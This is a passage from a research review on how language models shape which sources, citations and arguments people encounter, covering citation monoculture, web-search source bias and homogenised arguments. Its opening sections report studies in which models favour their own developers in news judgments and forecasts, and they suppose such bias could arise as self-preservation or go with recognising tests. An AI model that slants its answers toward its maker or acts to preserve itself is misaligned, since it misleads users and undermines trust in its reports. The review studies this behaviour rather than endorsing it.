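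Suppose, for example, that we rescale the judges' scores to run from 0 to 1. Impartial models average 0.50 on stories about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and 0.55 on the rest, because the xAI stories are worse. xAI's own models average 0.60 and 0.50. Their partiality is then

(0.60 − 0.50) − (0.50 − 0.55) = 0.15

which is close to xAI's actual score of 0.148. On the judges' five-point scale, that is about 0.6 of a point.

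Finke and Casper found strong evidence of partiality in models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, but none in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. When told that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data, a DeepSeek model answered that this did not justify more regulation and that OpenAI faced lawsuits over copyrighted data. A keyword search suggested that Anthropic's models questioned whether a story was genuine in 22 percent of answers about Anthropic, compared with 9 percent of answers about other companies.

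For each of the four companies whose models showed significant partiality, the newest model was the least partial. Developers may have reduced the problem, or newer models may be better at recognising when they are being tested. The results for DeepSeek and Alibaba rest on fewer stories than those for the other companies.

A company's name can also change a forecast. In one test from *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user quotes a post by Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of large language models. The user then asks how likely such models are to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's, by 2035. Some versions of the post tag an AI company. The question is about success by any company, so the tag should make no difference.

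Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3.2 points higher when the post tagged Anthropic, its maker, than when it tagged another company. Opus 4.8 behaved similarly, while Opus 4.6 showed a much smaller shift that came almost entirely from one wording. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 showed no shift towards OpenAI. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability about 3.9 points lower when the post tagged Google, though this difference also varied greatly with the wording.

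| Developer | Partiality on news stories | Shift in the AGI forecast when the post tags the developer |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | Not tested |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | About 3 points up in two models, less in a third |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | None in two models |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | Not tested |
| Meta | −0.003 | Not tested |
| Google | −0.011 | About 4 points down in one model |

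Betley and colleagues also asked models how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years, in prompts where the user was considering an investment in a named company. The three Claude models gave probabilities 2.3 to 6.5 percentage points lower when the company was Anthropic. Again the GPT models showed no shift, and Gemini was slightly less favourable to Google. This result is harder to interpret because a model might read the question as partly about the named company's prospects.

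These shifts are small, and the researchers developed their tests mainly on Claude models, which may make Claude look worse than its rivals. A user could hardly detect such a shift from one answer, and in the AGI test the models' reasoning mostly didn't mention a conflict of interest. The biases probably had little effect on Kauk's survey, which named no company, but they could matter to someone who asks whether a particular laboratory is making AI more dangerous.

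Neither study shows what caused the bias. Finke and Casper suggest that a company might train it in deliberately or produce it by accident, perhaps by training on its employees' writing. A model might also develop the bias by itself, as a means of self-preservation. Ordinary web text alone is unlikely to explain it, because every developer has access to much the same articles about xAI. A model also needs some information about who made it to favour its maker, and developers usually supply this in post-training or in instructions added to each conversation.

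### Which route explains the agreement?

Pretraining is the simpler explanation for why models from 33 developers gave such similar answers about extinction. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared three models chosen because their pretraining collections shared no component datasets. The text in these collections still expressed similar positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. The positions in the data correlated at 0.88 with those the models expressed, and the link was already present in most base models, which have had no post-training.

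Rival developers' models can therefore have similar opinions without the developers copying one another, because they all collect what people have written. A correlation across eight issues doesn't prove that the data caused the opinions, but the experiments on Chinese news and AI behaviour show that changes in pretraining text can have such effects. It is unknown whether separate collections are equally similar on AI risk.

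Post-training could produce the same agreement if developers rewarded similar answers or trained on one another's models. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested how opinions spread this way. They post-trained models on survey questions that divide Americans by party, education or religion, varying the proportion of answers from each side. They then used some of these models as teachers for other developers' models, which picked up the teachers' leanings even when the training text contained no explicit opinion questions.

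The same experiments show how post-training can turn a mild majority into near-unanimity. Let p be the proportion of training examples that give one side's answer, and a the proportion of the model's answers that agree with that side, leaving out answers that match neither. Post-training amplifies the imbalance if

a > p when p > 0.5

and likewise in the other direction. If 70 percent of the examples took one side and 85 percent of the model's answers did, the amplification would be 15 points. Liu and colleagues found amplification with all five of their training sequences when models answered directly questions that the training had covered. When the models reasoned first, their answers stayed close to the original proportions.

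Pretraining may therefore give rival models a common leaning that post-training then strengthens. This fits Ceron and colleagues' data, in which left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.7 to 2.6 times in the pretraining collections and by 4.5 to 6.3 times in two post-training collections. Nobody has tested whether this happens with AI risk, but if writing about extinction mentions loss of control more often than other causes, the same process could help explain why 88 percent of the answers in Kauk's survey chose it.

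Post-training better explains differences between developers' models, especially when a model favours the company that made it. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath (2025) found that models trained on the same preferences by different methods ended up with different values, so two laboratories could use the same ratings and still produce models that disagree.

Pretraining can also contribute to differences between models, particularly models from different countries. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026) notes that YandexGPT supports only Russian and English, so Russian texts may make up an unusually large share of its training data. But a developer's region also affects its moderation policies, and the effects of training data and moderation are hard to separate. There is less to explain on AI risk, since Kauk found only a small and uncertain difference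 between Chinese and American models.

Researchers could separate the two routes by giving the extinction question to several developers' base models and then to the finished versions. Pretraining would be the likely cause of any agreement already present in the base models, and post-training the likely cause if only the finished versions agreed. Base models continue text and don't reliably answer questions, so researchers would have to compare the probabilities the models assign to different figures.

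### The missing experiment

Nobody has yet trained matched models with and without one institution's writing on AI risk. A good version of the experiment would need at least four training collections:

| Change to the training collection | Purpose |
|---|---|
| None | Provides the baseline |
| Remove one institute's writing on AI risk, including copies | Tests the effect of losing that institute |
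| Remove the same amount of other writing on AI risk, chosen at random | Shows the effect of having less text on the subject |
| Double the weight of the institute's writing | Tests the effect of greater prominence |

After giving every model the same post-training, researchers would ask each one to estimate the chance of extinction, describe the main dangers in its own words and recommend what governments should do. The difference between the answers from the models in the second and third rows would measure the institute's particular influence. If the answers were the same, the institute's writing would have no more influence than anyone else's.

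Researchers would need to repeat each condition, because two models can differ by chance even when they train on the same text. Tice and colleagues could not afford repeats. They put the cost of one model at about $35,000, so three runs of each condition would cost about $420,000 at that scale. Adding the institute's text to an existing model would be much cheaper, but it would probably exaggerate the effect because the model would see that text last. Applying a second post-training recipe to the same base models would show whether changing the recipe or changing the text affects the answers more.

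The hardest part would be deciding what to remove. Deleting the institute's website would leave copies of its reports elsewhere. Searching for shared passages, as Waight and colleagues did, would find those copies but miss a journalist's summary in different words. If researchers also removed every text that made the same argument, they would measure the argument's influence rather than the institute's, because some of those texts would be by people who had never heard of the institute.

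## Which papers do models choose to cite?

People also ask models for references, and the papers a model names will probably gain more readers than those it leaves out. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) removed the reference lists from 166 machine-learning papers and had GPT-4 suggest a paper for each citation in the introductions. The 166 papers appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, and it had no web access, so it could not copy the missing lists. About 64 percent of its suggestions were real papers. These real papers had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the original references. The bias toward highly cited papers remained after the researchers controlled for publication year, title length, number of authors and venue.

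Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, ran a similar test with GPT-4o on 10,000 papers from many fields. Of the suggested papers that exist, about 90 percent were among the most-cited tenth for their field and year. Over 60 percent were in the top 1 percent, more than twice the rate for the references chosen by the human authors. The suggestions were about as close in subject to each paper as its actual references, so GPT-4o was taking the topic into account.

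Naser (2026), *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, also found high citation counts in the references of ten newer models. The references Naser could confirm had median counts between 359 and 1,132, depending on the model, compared with medians between 50 and 100 for the four fields in the study. This comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because some prompts asked for "the most important and influential papers" on a topic and others for the most significant recent advances. A human expert would also answer such requests with highly cited work. The two earlier studies are fairer because they compare the model's choices with human choices for the same papers.

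The bias also depends on what a citation is for. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, hid single sentences containing citations in 1,746 papers from language-technology conferences. Six models each wrote a replacement sentence and named as many papers as the original had cited. The models favoured highly cited papers most when citing work to support a claim. In those cases, the papers one model chose had about 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors chose. The gap was much smaller when the models cited work to disagree with or improve on it.

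The models wrote fewer critical sentences than the human authors did, between 11 and 17 percent of the total compared with 19 percent. They replaced a critical sentence with a supportive one in 12 to 31 percent of cases, and did the reverse much less often. Greenberg found a similar pattern in research on muscle disease, where later papers cited the evidence for a claim and neglected the evidence against it. A model that did the same with AI risk might cite a well-known estimate of the danger and leave out criticism of it.

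The models chose more widely than people do in one respect, because they rarely cited a paper's own authors or their direct collaborators. Where Liu and colleagues could trace co-authorship links, such citations made up less than 2 percent of the models' choices, compared with 7 to 10 percent of human authors' choices. In a close-knit field such as AI safety, this could bring in some outsiders, but only if they are already famous.

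### Familiarity or a taste for prestige?

These results might reflect a preference for prestigious papers, or just greater familiarity with them. A paper with a thousand citations appears in a thousand reference lists, so a model has many chances to learn its title and authors. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4.1 produce 100 references on computer science topics. Among those that matched real papers, the details were more accurate for highly cited papers, with a correlation of 0.75 between accuracy and the logarithm of the citation count. For papers with around 1,200 citations, GPT-4.1 reproduced the details almost word for word.

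Checking whether references exist makes the two explanations even harder to separate, because researchers can look up citation counts only for real papers. Suppose a model tries to cite 100 famous papers and 100 obscure ones. It gets 90 of the famous ones right but only 20 of the obscure ones, and garbles the rest beyond recognition. The confirmed list will be 82 percent famous papers, even though the model tried to cite both kinds equally often.

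Algaba and colleagues tested whether the loss of garbled references could explain their result. For each paper, they compared GPT-4o's real suggestions with an equal number of the most-cited references from the paper's own list. GPT-4o's suggestions still had higher citation counts, so the loss of garbled references cannot be the whole explanation. However, a model may recall famous papers more easily than obscure ones.

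Giving a model a list of suitable papers should solve the problem if it cites famous papers only because it can't recall others. If it favors prestigious papers, it will still pass over the obscure ones on the list.

### Choosing from a list without names or citation counts

Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, gave models such a list, made up of 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher. Each paper had between 50 and 500 citations, which ruled out both obscure papers and classics. The researchers kept the real titles and abstracts but removed the signs of prestige by inventing the authors' surnames, assigning publication years at random, and hiding the venues and citation counts.

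The researchers tested eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic using 120 prompts. Each prompt showed a model 30 of these papers, chosen at random, and asked for a short review or position piece that cited at most ten of them. For comparison, the researchers drew the same number of citations at random from the same sets of 30 papers.

When citations were chosen at random, the twelve most-cited papers, a tenth of the collection, received 15.6 percent of all citations. When models chose, the top twelve received between 23.3 and 30.2 percent. At the upper end, a model cited each of its top twelve about 30 times on average. A typical paper appeared about that often, so the model cited its top twelve most of the times they appeared.

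The models also never cited some papers. A paper appears in a quarter of the panels, and an indifferent model would cite a third of the papers in each panel, so each prompt has a 1/12 chance of leading to a citation for that paper. The chance that it goes uncited in all 120 prompts is

(1 − 1/12)¹²⁰ ≈ 0.00003

so even one uncited paper would be surprising. The models left between 2 and 20 of the 120 papers uncited.

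Alemohammad and colleagues use the term "citation monoculture" for different models favouring the same subset of papers. To measure it, they calculated how much more or less often than chance each model cited each paper. The average correlation between two models' preferences was 0.65, or 0.71 after a correction for noise. In effect, a single ranking of the papers, which all the models roughly followed, accounted for 68 to 73 percent of the variation across models. Models from different companies agreed almost as closely as models from the same company.

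Perhaps any competent reader would have favoured these papers. To check, the researchers gave 53 of the prompts to eight experts on knowledge distillation:

| Who chose (same 53 prompts) | Share of citations to the top tenth of papers (percent) | Papers never cited |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven models | 24.5 to 31.9 | 8 to 26 |
| Eight experts, pooled | 18.9 | 2 |
| Random choice | 18.7 | About 1.6 |

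The experts only selected papers, whereas the models also wrote about them, but the models' choices were about as concentrated when they only listed papers. The researchers estimate that any shared preference among the experts was at most about 7.5 percent as strong as the average model's.

This is weaker evidence about experts than it seems, because one person completed 41 of the 53 prompts. Oddly, the experts' choices also looked random. The papers they favoured in one half of the prompts did not predict which they favoured in the other half, and the main expert's choices looked random even when analysed alone. The prompts named only a broad topic, so the experts may have seen little reason to prefer one relevant paper to another. The results suggest that people who know the field may not rank papers as the models do, but they don't suggest that the experts chose better papers.

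### What does this say about cumulative advantage?

Merton's chemists relied on authors' names because they could not read everything. The models in this experiment converged on the same papers even though they had no real names or citation counts to rely on, so visible prestige can't explain the convergence.

Authors' names can still affect which papers a model prefers when it can see them. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2025) gave four models lists of real papers and changed only the authors' names. When a list had unequal numbers of male and female names, GPT-4o favoured papers with male names, while the other three models showed no consistent preference for either sex. In the experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, the invented surnames and years together accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in GPT-5 mini's preferences, and most of that came from the surnames. None of these names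 belonged to a famous researcher, so a well-known name might have a larger effect.

Alemohammad and colleagues offer two explanations for the convergence. The first is that the models learned which papers the field considers central, because their training data included many papers that discussed some of these 120 more often, or more favourably, than others. The second is that similar training may have led all the models to treat a certain kind of abstract as more worth citing, whoever wrote it and however often others have cited it.

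To test whether GPT-5 mini was recognising the papers' exact wording, the researchers first had other models rewrite the titles and abstracts. In the four best rewrites, which kept the meaning but almost none of the original phrases, GPT-5 mini's preferences hardly changed. The researchers also moved each title and abstract to a different place in the experiment, with a new surname, year and set of competitors, and the preference moved with the text. This rules out memorised wording, but a model could still recognise a paper by its idea, as a physicist would recognise a paraphrase of Einstein's first paper on relativity.

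A simple program given only titles and abstracts could partly predict the models' shared preferences, with a correlation of 0.47 on papers it had not seen. The models tended to favour papers about the core method, which used words such as "teacher" and "student", over papers that applied it to video, speech or medicine. This could reflect a shared taste or a consensus they absorbed, since researchers may discuss papers about the core method most.

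The best evidence comes from later rounds, when the models also chose among papers that models had written during the experiment. These papers had no reputation that the models could have learned in training. Each model still favoured some of them over others, but the correlation between different models' preferences was only 0.20, compared with 0.68 for the real papers. A shared taste should have produced agreement on the new papers too, so this is some evidence that the models learned a consensus about the real papers in training. It isn't conclusive, because the model-written papers may have differed less in whatever qualities the models respond to. Human-written papers published after the models' training ended would provide a better test.

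If models have absorbed a consensus about AI risk, a famous institute will keep its advantage even when its name is hidden, because the models will have learned its arguments from their training data. This would be a form of cumulative advantage. If models instead share a preference for a certain style, an unknown author who writes in that style could do as well as a famous institute. The models' choices would still be narrow, but they wouldn't especially favour prominent sources.

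### Why doesn't mixing models help more?

If each model had its own favourite papers, people could get a broader set of references by consulting several models. Alemohammad and colleagues measured how much this would help by counting the papers that two reference lists share. Two random lists of ten from 120 papers share 0.83 papers on average. Two lists from the same model, written for different prompts, shared about 0.50 more. When the researchers drew the lists from all eleven models equally, the excess fell only to 0.36, which is 72 percent of the single-model excess.

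The formula for the effective number of independent judges explains why. If n models have equally strong preferences, and every pair of them correlates at r, an equal mixture keeps this fraction of the excess:

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

As with the judges' errors, mixing cancels only what the models don't share. With eleven models, the fraction is 68 percent if r is 0.65 and 74 percent if r is 0.71. The researchers measured 72 percent, which is between the two.

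The researchers then looked for the best possible mixture instead of an equal one. This mixture used only the three least concentrated of the eleven models, and it still kept 55 percent of the excess on prompts they had not used to choose it. The best single model kept 60 percent, so most of the improvement came from avoiding the most selective models, and combining several added little.

### What happens when models cite model-written papers?

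Alemohammad and colleagues continued the experiment for eleven more rounds with eight OpenAI and Google models. They left out Anthropic's models, which kept exceeding the limit of ten citations. After each round, the 120 papers that a model had just written joined the collection, so by the end only one paper in twelve was real.

At the start, the models cited real papers 33 percent of the times they saw them. By the last round, this rate had risen to 63 percent on average, and to 92 percent for one model. But real papers' share of all citations fell from 100 percent to 15.6 percent because so few real papers still appeared in each panel.

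Competition for the ten places can explain both without any change in the models' preferences. Suppose a model always cites real papers first. If all 30 papers in a panel are real, each has a one-in-three chance of being cited. If only three are real, all three are cited and the other seven places go to generated papers. The researchers confirmed this effect by comparing panels within the same round. For the model with the strongest effect, each additional real paper in a panel lowered another real paper's chance of a citation by about 3 percentage points. They don't attribute the whole rise to competition, since the later generated papers also received fewer citations than the earlier ones.

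This was not cumulative advantage, because a citation never made a paper more likely to appear in later panels. In the real world, a citation might have that effect if AI-assisted papers enter the literature and other people copy their references.

### Would models choose the same way on AI risk?

Knowledge distillation is a narrow technical subject, and its researchers mostly agree on the problem they are trying to solve. People who write about AI risk disagree about what the problem is, so a preference shared by models could do more damage there. If models favoured general statements of a problem over particular cases, as they did with distillation, they might cite a theoretical paper on misaligned goals and pass over a study of one discriminatory hiring tool. But they might choose differently on a subject where researchers openly disagree.

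When Alemohammad and colleagues removed the limit of ten citations in a pilot study, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices were indistinguishable from chance. A long literature review on AI risk could therefore be much less selective than a chatbot's short answer with three or four references.

Naser's topics included methods for aligning language models, learning from human feedback and safety tests for AI systems, but Naser reports results only for AI and language technology as a whole. The full dataset is public, so researchers could count how many of the papers on these topics came from each laboratory, university and independent institute. They would learn little about governance or extinction, which were not among the topics.

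The method that Alemohammad and colleagues used would also work for AI risk. Researchers could collect papers by laboratories, safety institutes and their critics, and show each model the same sets of papers with the real authors' names, with invented names, and with the names swapped between famous and obscure authors. If the models favoured the safety institutes' papers under every name, the researchers would still have to find out whether the models recognised the arguments or were responding only to the style.

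## Does web search broaden the sources models use?

A model that cites from memory can name only work it has learned about, most of which is famous. Web search removes that limit, so a model could find a critic's blog or a report from last week, but it could also return to the same few websites every time.

### From question to cited page

An LLM-based search engine usually splits the question into simpler searches, ranks the pages that come back, chooses the most relevant passages and writes an answer with citations (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025, *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*). A source's prominence can affect each step.

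When a model rewrites a question as a search query, it may add names from its training data. Asked whether AI is dangerous, it might search for "Hinton AI extinction", which would favour pages that mention Hinton. Some systems also change their searches from one run to the next. *Ask Again* (2026) examined 400 sets of repeated questions for each system. Perplexity used a single search query throughout 298 of its sets, and ChatGPT did so in 2.

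Ordinary search engines favour prominent sites more directly, because they rank pages partly by links and reputation. Zhang and colleagues compared six AI search tools with Google and Bing. When an AI tool cited a domain that Bing had also returned, that domain ranked first on Bing 23 percent of the time. The figure for Google was 15 percent. If the tools had picked at random from about ten results, both figures would be near 10 percent. But the first result is often also the most relevant, so this isn't clear evidence that the tools favour sites because of their rank.

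There is better evidence about how models choose among search results. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search for products, hotels and scholarly papers. They then took pairs of results that met the same requirements and swapped their apparent source websites, leaving the titles and text unchanged. In scholarly search, models chose the same item 9 to 21 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a website they preferred.

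The preference could outweigh quality. Song and colleagues also looked at pairs in which one result met one fewer requirement than the other and the model chose only one of the two. When the worse result came from a website the model preferred and the better one from a website it avoided, the model typically chose the worse result 68 percent of the time. When the websites were reversed, it chose the worse result 2 percent of the time.

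But models don't always prefer famous websites. Ten of the 12 models preferred Booking.com, but half avoided Expedia, which is also very well known. Song and colleagues suggest that models learn to use a website's name as a shortcut. The researchers trained three small models on choices between products. In 80 percent of the examples, the better product carried the name of a particular invented shop. Afterwards the models chose that shop 70 to 75 percent of the time, even when both products were equally good. A model could learn in the same way to trust an institute whose name often accompanied good work.

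Models also relied less on the shop's name when Song and colleagues added the same suitable price to both products. As with the scientists Azoulay and colleagues studied, reputation seems to count for more when quality is hard to judge.

Finally, a model may write much of its answer from memory, whatever it has retrieved. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Shift*, asked GPT-4o to rank well-known products using passages from the web. On average, 16 percent of the names in its rankings appeared in none of the passages. Swapping two names throughout the passages moved well-known names by 2.6 places on average and obscure ones by 4.6, so the passages seem to have mattered less when the model already knew the subject. If models already know the subject of extinction risk well, web search may change their citations more than their opinions.

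The citations are also an incomplete record of what the model read. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) describes an analysis of roughly 14,000 conversations, which found a substantial gap between the pages models apparently visited and the pages they cited.

Deep-research tools search repeatedly before writing a long report, and each search can depend on the last. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the Chinese property company Ke Holdings, gave two models 200 medical questions and a fixed set of studies for each question. They scored each study from −1 to 1 according to which side of the question it supported. When the supporting studies came first instead of the opposing ones, the average score of the studies a model read changed by 0.24. Some of this was chance, since the models searched for only four rounds. Still, early results can influence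 a long report much as early citations influence how often a paper is later cited, except that the process starts again with each question.

### Do AI tools cite less popular sites?

AI search systems do use less popular sites than ordinary search does, but the difference is often small. For *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (2025), Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues sent 4,706 queries to Google's ordinary search and five AI search systems. Of the sites in Google's ordinary results, 89 percent were among the million most popular on the web, compared with 81 to 86 percent for the AI systems. More than half the domains in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, were missing from the ordinary top ten. The researchers work at German universities and a Max Planck institute, and list no funder in their acknowledgements.

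GPT-4o was an exception. When free to decide whether to search, it cited the fewest sites from the top million, but those sites had a median popularity rank of 1,124, compared with 2,352 for ordinary Google results.

*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a university study of 11,500 queries, found a larger difference in the first source listed. That source came from one of the web's thousand most popular sites for 53 percent of queries in ordinary Google search, 40 percent in AI Overviews and 33 percent in Gemini.

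Part of the difference arises because some publishers block crawlers. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including *The New York Times*, Reuters and *Nature*, all of which block the crawler Google uses to obtain pages for Gemini. As with Common Crawl, this blocking may favour advocates over newspapers.

### Less popular but still concentrated

Other studies find that a few sites receive most of the citations. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed about 33,000 news citations in answers to real users' questions. The Gini coefficient was 0.83 for OpenAI's models, 0.77 for Perplexity's and 0.69 for Google's. Reuters received 23 percent of the OpenAI models' news citations. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, put 32 Swiss consumer questions to four AI tools almost daily for about six weeks and found Gini coefficients between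 0.63 and 0.83. Schulte is affiliated with Aurora Intelligence, which supplied some of the data.

These findings are compatible with those of Kirsten and colleagues, because a system can cite sites that fewer people visit and still concentrate its citations on a small number of them. Suppose an ordinary search engine and an AI tool each answer 100 questions about AI risk, with ten citations per answer. The search engine spreads its citations over 100 newspapers, encyclopedias and government sites, while the AI tool always cites the same ten specialist institutes and forums.

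| | Search engine | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Sites cited | 100 | 10 |
| Citations per site | 10 | 100 |
| Typical popularity rank | 500 | 200,000 |
| HHI | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Gini among cited sites | 0 | 0 |

The AI tool's sources are much less popular and ten times as concentrated. The Gini coefficient does not capture this because it measures only inequality among the sites each system cites.

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) similarly found that, for political claims, two of OpenAI's search models had the same ten most-cited sources, and both cited specialist fact-checking sites more than any other kind. Chen and colleagues found weaker convergence with consumer products. When they asked about niche brands instead of famous ones, the proportion of unique domains fell from 74 to 69 percent, and different AI tools' sources overlapped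 slightly more.

A system can also be concentrated even if its sources change every day. Schulte and colleagues measured overlap as the number of sources that two lists share, divided by the number that appear in either. The average from one day to the next was between 0.34 and 0.42, which they describe as about 65 percent of sources changing. That makes the turnover sound greater than it is. If two lists of ten share five sources, the overlap is

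5 / (10 + 10 − 5) ≈ 0.33

even though half of each list is the same. Suppose that a tool cites the same five sites every day, along with five it has never cited before. After 45 days it will have cited 230 sites, and the five regulars, about 2 percent of them, will have half of all the citations.

The reported Gini coefficients need careful reading. Schulte and colleagues repeated the same few questions, so a site that suited one question could collect dozens of citations. A long list of sites with one or two citations each also raises the coefficient. In Yang's data, Perplexity's models had a higher Gini coefficient than Google's because they cited many more outlets just once or twice, even though their top 20 outlets had a smaller share of citations (28.5 percent against 31.9 percent).

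AI search can be highly concentrated and still be less concentrated than ordinary search. Zhang and colleagues tested 55,936 queries, largely from trending topics, especially entertainment and sport. They found lower Gini coefficients, which indicate less concentration, for all six AI tools than for Google or Bing, though not every difference was statistically significant. However, the AI tools gave only 4.3 links per answer on average, compared with about ten for the search engines, so a user could see fewer sources for any one question.

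News may be different. *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms of access* (Nielsen, 2026) used results from the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, which had put 100 made-up news queries to four AI tools. Nielsen found that concentration across news brands, measured by the HHI, was far higher for every tool than for any way British people reached online news in 2017, including search engines, social media and going directly to a news site.

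Nielsen cautions that the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Most of the 2017 figures come from tracking what real people read, while the AI figures come from researchers' prompts. Each prompt counts equally, but real users ask some questions far more often than others, and their habits may have changed since 2017. The comparison is a good reason to track people's use of AI tools, but it can't show how much AI has concentrated their news reading.

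### Auditing the sources on AI risk

There appears to be no published audit of which institutions AI assistants or deep-research tools cite on AI risk. The closest work is by Grossman and colleagues, whose debate questions included whether the military should use robots and whether doctors should use AI for diagnosis. A third of Google's AI Overviews on the debate questions opened by taking a side, so it matters whose writing they draw on.

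An audit could start with 40 fixed questions. Some would be broad, such as "What are the main risks of AI?", and others would be about a particular danger, such as loss of control, discriminatory hiring tools or concentrated power. If every question were about extinction, the tools would cite institutes that study extinction, and the auditors could mistake the effect of their own questions for a bias in the tools. Each question would also need a reworded version. Grossman and colleagues found that trivial edits, such as changing "what is" to "what's", reduced the similarity of AI Overviews' sources from 0.69 to 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1.

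The auditors would put the questions to several assistants and deep-research tools, and to Google and Bing for comparison. They would also ask the same assistants for references with web search turned off, to see whether search broadens the sources each assistant uses.

Schulte and colleagues recommend running each question at least eight times when measuring sources. With 40 questions and eight AI systems, eight runs would produce 2,560 answers, or about 11,000 citations at the average rate Zhang and colleagues found. Many citations would point to the same pages, so people would have far fewer pages to read. Where a tool shows which pages it opened, the auditors should record those too.

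Coders should record both who published a page and who first made the claim in it, because counting domains alone can misstate how concentrated the sources are. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, counted each web host separately and found a Gini of 0.895 for Baidu's AI answers in Chinese. The most-cited hosts included three of Baidu's own services, so counting by company would have made the concentration look even greater. For LessWrong, counting by domain would overstate concentration, because the site carries the work of many institutions.

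Existing lists could supply the first institution codes. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) lists safety organisations such as the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI. The civil-society reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* include groups with other concerns, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation. The coders would have to add new institutions as they found them, or critics outside these groups would all be coded as "other".

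Two people would code the framing of each cited passage without seeing who published it. Otherwise they might label a passage "loss of control" just because it came from an institute known for that view. The auditors could then compare how concentrated the passages are among institutions with how varied their framings are, since many institutions may share one framing.

The audit would measure concentration but not explain it. To find out how much a famous name matters, researchers could swap the names on the passages the tools retrieve, as already suggested for papers. If the models chose the same passages after the swap, any advantage for famous institutes would have to come from the search rankings or what the institutes write.

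## Which viewpoints go missing when models converge?

Counting the institutions and framings in models' answers doesn't show which arguments are missing. For that, researchers need to know what people say about the same questions. For *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,039 short essays from 195 debates in *The New York Times* and 448 longer ones from 61 forums in the magazine *Boston Review*. They had five leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and MiniMax, write 23,381 essays on the same questions.

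Another model then picked out each essay's main argument and judged which arguments were substantially the same. It agreed with each of two human annotators on 93 percent of the pairs they checked. An argument counted as unique if nobody else in the same group made it. For example, if two of five writers make the same argument and the other three each make a different one, the unique rate is 60 percent.

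In the *Times* debates, 65.3 percent of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 percent of the models'. In the *Boston Review* forums, the figures were 78.6 and 18.4 percent. The models repeated the same arguments, which were mostly ordinary ones, since 77 percent of those in the *Times* debates matched something a human writer had said.

One debate, about Silicon Valley's growing influence in Washington, comes close to AI policy. All five models wrote that technology experts can modernise government services but that their industry's power threatens democratic accountability, and all five began with the word "While". One human writer argued that the industry's lack of demographic diversity leaves it blind to many citizens' needs. Another argued that the industry lobbies much as any other innovative industry does, and that the government should build its own expertise.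 No model produced either argument, even when Kim and colleagues asked for a varied set of essays.

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Kim and colleagues represented each model by its most typical argument, which hides its less typical ones, much as Kauk's averaging did. Editors also invited the human writers, presumably hoping they would disagree, and five people chosen at random might repeat one another more. But these choices seem unlikely to account for the whole difference between 65 and 3 percent. Memorisation of old debates doesn't seem to explain it either. In the six most recent *Boston Review* forums, some of which took place after the models' training had ended, 84.0 percent of human arguments were unique, compared with 35.6 percent of the models'.

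Models also gave mostly the same reasons for their conclusions. In 16 debates where several people and all five models shared a main argument, 41.0 percent of the people's supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1 percent of the models' points. People more often named a particular case or remedy, such as the flooding from Hurricane Sandy or bicycle lanes physically separated from traffic. Models more often cited general principles and unnamed research.

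### Asking for variety

Users can ask for more variety. When Kim and colleagues told each model to write a set of essays that differed as much as possible, 45 to 82 percent of its main arguments were unique, depending on the model. But a typical model still produced only about half of the distinct arguments that people had made.

Together, the five models found 73.9 percent of the human arguments. They found 98.1 percent of those that several writers had made but only 67.8 percent of those that one writer had made. If s is the share of arguments with several authors, then

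98.1s + 67.8(1 − s) = 73.9

so s is about 0.2. One-off arguments were therefore about four fifths of the total, and a little arithmetic shows that they made up more than 98 percent of the arguments that every model missed. "One-off" is a rough measure of rarity, however. The debates had about five writers each, so a view that only one of them expressed could still be common among the public.

Post-training may encourage this pattern. Kim and colleagues tested six automated evaluators, including reward models, which developers use to score answers during training. All six tended to favor essays with common arguments over essays with unique ones. Among the human essays, common arguments won in 59 to 75 percent of debates, though the lowest figure could be due to chance. When a person and a model made the same argument, five of the six evaluators favored the model's essay at least 89 percent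 of the time. Common arguments may be better on average, and the study did not measure which arguments were sound. But training a model to score well with these evaluators would reward it for making common arguments.

### Are the answers getting narrower?

Wright and colleagues found that the variety in AI systems' answers has risen since 2022. They extracted 70 million claims from models' answers to 200 differently worded requests about each topic. Variety rose in every family of models except Alibaba's Qwen, and the largest increases came with Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5, both from 2025.

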